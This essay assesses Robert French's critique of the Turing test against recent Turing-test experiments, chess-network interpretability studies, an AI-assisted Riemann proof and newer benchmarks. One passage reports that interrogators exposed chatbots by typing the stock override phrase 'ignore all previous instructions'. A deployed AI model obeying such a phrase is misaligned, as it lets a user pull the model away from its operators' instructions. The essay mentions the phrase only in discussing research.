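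One of Jones and Bergen's findings counts against French. He expected questions about human experiences to expose a machine that had never fallen off a bicycle, but they were among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models' training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so the models can imitate people who have felt these things. Such text is close to the second-hand experience French had in mind in April 2012.

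These were not subcognitive questions of the kind French designed. A question about what it is like to be in love has thousands of acceptable answers, and the machine needs only one. French's interrogator needs fifty to a hundred ratings to compare with human averages. A conversation of eight messages leaves room for about four questions, and even the fifteen-minute conversations, with a median of 22 messages, leave room for about eleven. The interrogator could ask about several made-up names in each message, but nobody making small talk would have thought to do so.

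The strategies that worked best are a little more encouraging for French. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as "ignore all previous instructions". "Flugblogs" is also a nonsense word, although French wanted an opinion about it. Few interrogators used these strategies, and Jones and Bergen warn that those who did may have been better at the game. Likewise, the questions about experience may have done badly partly because weaker interrogators asked them.

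*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to French's questions. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests in which judges, most of them human, decided whether an answer came from a person or a machine. One of the tasks was word association, which draws on the same store of connections as French's questions. The researchers describe the gap between people and AI across these tasks as narrowing, which counts against French's forecast but does not mean that the gap has closed.

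If "a Turing test" means a short conversation with an ordinary interrogator, French's forecast failed in a little over twelve years. He can fairly reply that he specified a no-holds-barred test in the same essay. On that reading the forecast still stands, but mainly because these experiments barely tested it. Turing might have agreed with him about the harder test. In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked Turing how long a machine would need to stand a chance with no questions barred. Turing answered "at least 100 years", as quoted by Temtsin and colleagues. Even so, French's reason for his forecast looks weaker than it did in 2012, because interrogators who ask about living a human life have so far had little success.

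### Slang, slips and feigned ignorance

French also complained that the test rewards the wrong things. He asked whether anybody really needs computers that make spelling mistakes or add numbers incorrectly in order to fool people. The researchers in New Zealand built something close to this when they prompted GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent grammatical errors and leave out needless punctuation.

The San Diego results support this complaint much better than they support his forecast. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games without the persona and 73 per cent with it. The model had the same knowledge both times, and the main change was an instruction to act like a shy young person who uses slang. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by mentioning style, such as a typo. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real human, and one interrogator chose a candidate who "didn't know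 something that any AI should know". A machine that knows a great deal therefore has to hide it. Some people picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI.

Bergen accepts much of this. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release about the study, he said that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing off their knowledge. He thinks the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than the mathematical and logical intelligence he believes Turing had in mind.

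Jones and Bergen deny that tricks fully explain the machines' success. To win most of its games, a machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it, and they think slang alone could not achieve that. They are probably right. GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to make mistakes and still lost, and in a preliminary test of five prompts on seven models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did best, so the choice of model matters too. The human candidates, however, had no persona to help them, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. If people can improve their chances of passing for human by pretending to be someone else, the test is a poor guide to intelligence, much as French said.

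Bergen also remarked that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Working this out seems to require more intelligence than using slang does, and GPT-4.5 had to do it for itself when it was given no persona. The 36 per cent of games it won that way may be a better measure of its intelligence than the widely reported 73 per cent it won with a persona.

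## French's alternative of machines that understand and converse without imitating people

French wanted researchers to keep trying to build intelligent machines after giving up on the Turing test. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, he proposed building computers that develop their own ways of understanding the world and can talk usefully with people. He relied mainly on an argument about chess to answer the objection that computers only calculate.

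### From brute-force search to understanding

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world's leading chess player, Garry Kasparov, by evaluating about 200 million positions a second. It used brute-force search, which examines a huge number of possibilities, most of them useless. French pointed out that the brain also does mindless calculation at its lowest level, across about 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. If a brain made of mindless parts can think, then having mindless parts does not rule out thought in a computer.

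He then asked readers to imagine that human survival depended on good computer chess. Engineers would keep improving their programs, partly by hand and partly with automatic methods modelled on natural selection. Deep Blue's approach would soon lose out, because it wasted nearly all its computation on positions of no interest. French thought this had already happened. Pocket Fritz 4, which ran on a handheld computer, examined only about 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. Yet he counted it among the programs rated higher than any human player had ever been.

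More speculatively, French suggested that the same pressure could lead programs to form internal representations of the board, meaning structures that stand for something in the game and that the program uses to choose moves. As these became richer and better organised, he thought it would be reasonable to credit the program with "a minimal understanding of certain board positions". This follows from his view that understanding rests on the ability to construct internal representations, put them in context and use them.

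French extended the argument to Watson, the IBM system that beat two of the best players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. If Watson had to compete against more efficient programs of the same kind, he saw no reason why its calculations should not become as layered and well organised as a brain's. Watson still fell short of that, and the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2012) recalled in *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* that it had answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities. She also noted that the quiz did not require much of what makes conversation difficult, such as keeping track of what people have already said and why they are asking.

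The inference from efficiency to representation is the weak step, because a chess program can save effort just by skipping positions that cannot affect its choice. Suppose it has found a move that wins a pawn, and then finds that a second move loses a bishop to the first reply it checks. It can skip every other reply, since none could make the second move better than the first. In the best case, this shortcut reduces a search of a million positions to about two thousand and leads to the same move, yet nobody would call it understanding. Conventional chess programs rely heavily on such shortcuts, so Pocket Fritz's low figure is weak evidence that it represented the game in any new way.

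### Concepts inside chess networks

Researchers can now look for the representations that French had to imagine, because the strongest chess programs contain neural networks. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and nobody rewarded it for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's network still encoded many human chess concepts.

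Leela Chess Zero, a program of the same type, normally combines its network with a search, but the network can also play alone, choosing each move from the current position. This takes French's trend about as far as it can go. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) let the network play without search on the website Lichess, where it earned ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300, roughly the level of a strong amateur.

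The network seems to do some of its looking ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues slightly changed a position, copied the network's internal activity for one square of the changed board into its processing of the original, and measured how much less the network favored the correct move. The effect was unusually large for squares where later moves would land. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly from one position to another.

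The network builds and uses these representations, as French's account requires, but it can fail to use them correctly. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network arrived at the winning move partway through its processing and then chose a different move, usually a quieter one. Some of the missed wins were checkmates in two moves. When the researchers adjusted the network to counter its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. A machine can therefore give a wrong answer even when it has represented the right one.

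The best evidence for French's step comes from an attempt to teach people concepts found in AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns of internal activity that were consistently stronger in the lines of play AlphaZero chose than in those it examined and rejected. They kept a pattern only if positions illustrating it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve. They also discarded patterns that fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

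Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, tempting Black to chase it off with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The seemingly wasted move weakened the black king by drawing the pawn forward. Without that weakness, White's later queen sacrifice would have lost the game.

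The study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied other positions. It also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers accept that the grandmasters may have partly learned to look for stranger moves in general. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could learn a pruning shortcut this way. AlphaZero's network apparently contained ideas that people could learn from examples and apply to positions they had not seen.

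Another network did worse on such tests. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching. They tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Their best method for detecting whether the network registered a knight outpost (a secure advanced square for a knight) was right 84 per cent of the time in ordinary chess and 72 per cent in Chess960. Someone who understands why a knight is strong on a particular square still understands it when the pieces start in different places. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The fall could partly reflect the detection method, which they had trained on ordinary chess, but the network's own play also drops to near amateur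 level in Chess960.

Efficiency therefore does not guarantee understanding, though some networks have developed the sort of representations French predicted. Whether those networks understand anything depends on his definition of understanding, which is easy to meet. A car's navigation system stores a map, locates the car on it and uses both to choose a route, so it seems to have a minimal understanding of roads. French could accept this, because he claimed only minimal understanding. But then how far a machine's understanding extends matters more than whether it has any, and shuffling the pieces tests that better than another match against a champion.

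### A computer that admits to being one

French imagined a machine telling him frankly that it is a computer. It asks him to avoid questions that require a body to answer, such as what it feels like to fall off a bicycle, and offers to discuss romantic poetry, China's one-child policy or the financial crisis. "I can't pass a Turing Test, but so what?" it adds, since it can still be interesting to talk to.

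The computer explains how it could have anything worth saying by comparing itself to a priest who counsels couples before their weddings. The priest has never married but has spent a lifetime talking to people who have. His picture of marriage may be less accurate than theirs, but it is still good enough to give them insight. The computer thinks it could talk about hitting a hand with a hammer on the same basis.

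This is persuasive up to a point. The priest lacks the experience of marriage, but he has had parents and friends, and he knows from his own life what it is like to be lonely or lose his temper. The computer has experienced none of this. French can consistently say that second-hand knowledge is too patchy to survive a hostile interrogator but good enough for a useful conversation, because a useful conversation requires much less. He assumes, however, that the computer would meet this lower standard. Marriage advice that is nearly right can still do harm, and the couple may be unable to spot the error.

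The computer's list of topics is also a bit odd. It will discuss romantic poetry but not pins and needles, yet Keats begins "Ode to a Nightingale" with an aching heart and a drowsy numbness. French had argued in 1990 that bodily associations run through ordinary language. If so, the computer cannot avoid them by declining a few questions, and it would have to rely on the priest's method nearly everywhere.

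French wrote that computers will make connections between patterns that people have missed, and that we will have to concede that this is understanding "even if that understanding is not isomorphic to our own", that is, even if its structure differs from ours. He compared talking to such a machine with talking to people from other cultures, who enrich our view of the world because theirs is different. But people from other cultures have the same kind of body as we do and can correct a visitor who has misunderstood them. With a machine, it is harder to tell unfamiliar understanding from none. One sign of understanding would be that people learn something from the machine that they can use without it, as the grandmasters seem to have done.

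### Theorems worth publishing

French named several challenges to replace the Turing test, including finding the matching elements in two different pictures and discovering links between diseases and people's behaviour or environment. He also wanted programs to discover and prove elegant new theorems that journals would publish for their mathematical merit, not because a computer had produced them.

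On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it proved exactly the right statement, ran it through several independent checkers, and certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

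The result meets French's main condition, that nobody should have to make allowances for the machine when judging its work. It meets his other conditions less well. Riemann had supplied the conjecture, so Claude did not have to discover what to prove, and Alpöge guided the work. The proof is also not elegant. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper to explain it. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines of Lean, appeared five days after the first, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer.

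The Association for Human Mathematics objected on the day of the announcement that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000, is also waiting for people to understand it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute requires mathematicians to understand and broadly accept a proof, and does not regard a computer check as enough.

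Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had explained their worries about such results in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work.

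Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. He pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one person. He wrote that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, as it does with some human ones. The comparison is fair on length, but the people who wrote those pages understood their own parts and could answer questions about them.

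The medallists' objection is close to French's complaint about the Turing test. In both cases, people treated an achievement as a sign of something deeper, and then engineers aimed at the achievement itself. The objection also applies to French's theorem challenge. But the medallists are concerned with what people understand, while French's claim was about what machines understand, so the Riemann proof could support both. The proof is a weaker example of what he wanted from conversation, because until Claude or somebody else can explain the new ideas, people know that the hypothesis is true but little about why.

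French also predicted that progress would depend directly on how "cleanly and unambiguously" researchers can represent a problem. Chess fits this prediction, and mathematics fits it very well. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, already had an exact statement in Lean's library, and a computer could check whether the proof was complete.

Open conversation does not fit the rule. Nobody has a clean representation of what makes a remark about Rimbaud worth hearing, yet language models became good enough at small talk to pass short Turing tests. The rule could still hold if engineers turned conversation into a clean problem, predicting the next piece of text, but almost any problem might have a clean substitute of this sort, so the rule would then predict very little. The rule is also awkward for French's own programme, because meaningful conversation, which he wanted most, is among the least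 clean problems in the essay. It may work better for measuring progress than for making it, since researchers can say exactly when a theorem is proved but not when a conversation is good.

### How to tell whether a conversation is any good

The main gap in French's proposal is that he did not say how anyone would recognise a machine that interacts with people in the "highly meaningful, informative way" he wanted. The Turing test does produce a result, though it may measure the wrong thing.

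Asking people whether they enjoyed the conversation would not be enough. In *On the Significance of Turing's Test*, a letter to Communications of the ACM, the software engineer David Parnas recalled that ELIZA could hold an apparently interesting conversation with no information about its subject. He said that its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had meant to show that passing the Turing test was trivial, but it is harder than that, since most interrogators in San Diego recognised ELIZA as a machine. Parnas's example is still a problem for French, because a person can find a conversation meaningful when the program has contributed almost nothing to it.

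Parnas was responding to Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, who had taken up French's argument in September 2014, after the publicity about Eugene Goostman. Vardi quoted French's line that it was time for the test "to take a bow and leave the stage". Vardi considered Turing's choice of the imitation game arbitrary, and remarked that Mr Spock of *Star Trek* would fail it badly and that Turing himself might have too. He still favoured judging machines by what they do, but proposed replacing the single test with many, each for a different aspect of intelligent behaviour. Machines had already passed some of these, such as chess, but not yet others, such as understanding text.

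Others were designing tests along these lines. Scientific American described one by Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern that used sentences a reader can interpret only with background knowledge, such as the properties of materials. The company Nuance offered $25,000 to the first system to win. Another proposal would have tested perception and physical action, which Turing's test leaves out.

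A set of tests allows partial success and shows where a machine is weak. But it does not settle which tests belong in the set, and a different program could pass each one without any of the programs being good to talk to. Parnas went further than Vardi and wanted computer scientists to replace the big questions about intelligence with small practical ones, such as whether anyone can trust a computer to park a car. That kind of question is easier to answer, but it would suit French's computer less well, because a discussion of the financial crisis has no comparably clear measure of success.

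Grosz proposed the closest thing to a test of French's alternative, published in the same winter as his essay. She asked whether a computer could work as a member of a team, over a long period and in changing conditions, so that the people on the team "will not notice it is not human". The computer would then use language for a purpose beyond winning a game. It would need to model what its teammates know and prefer, and to recover from its mistakes. Her group had already studied one of these skills, deciding when to interrupt a colleague with news, which is a small part of meaningful interaction but one that researchers can measure. In the simplest version, the computer should interrupt if the expected benefit of the information outweighs the disruption.

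Taken literally, Grosz's question still requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person, so French's computer would fail because its first sentence says that it is a computer. Grosz says, however, that the machine need not act like a person or be mistaken for one, as long as it doesn't baffle its teammates so badly that they wonder whether it is thinking. On this reading, a machine could admit to being a computer and still pass, and the question's wording about not noticing is stricter than she intends. Her test also permits degrees of success, since a system could start with simple tasks and work up to harder ones.

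A more recent measure, the Remote Labor Index, does not test whether machines resemble people. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients have paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. French would presumably approve of this approach, because it uses human work only as a standard of quality and does not reward an agent for imitating human typing mistakes.

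But the index scores only finished products. It doesn't measure whether the machine asks the client a good question, persuades the client that the project is a bad idea, or simply leaves a person better informed. To measure how much people learn, researchers could use the method of the grandmaster study and test what people can do before and after they talk to the machine, with a comparison group who spend the same time reading or talking to a human expert. A program like ELIZA, which might please people but would teach them nothing, would score poorly. The test would work for conversations about the financial crisis, but less well for conversations about Rimbaud.
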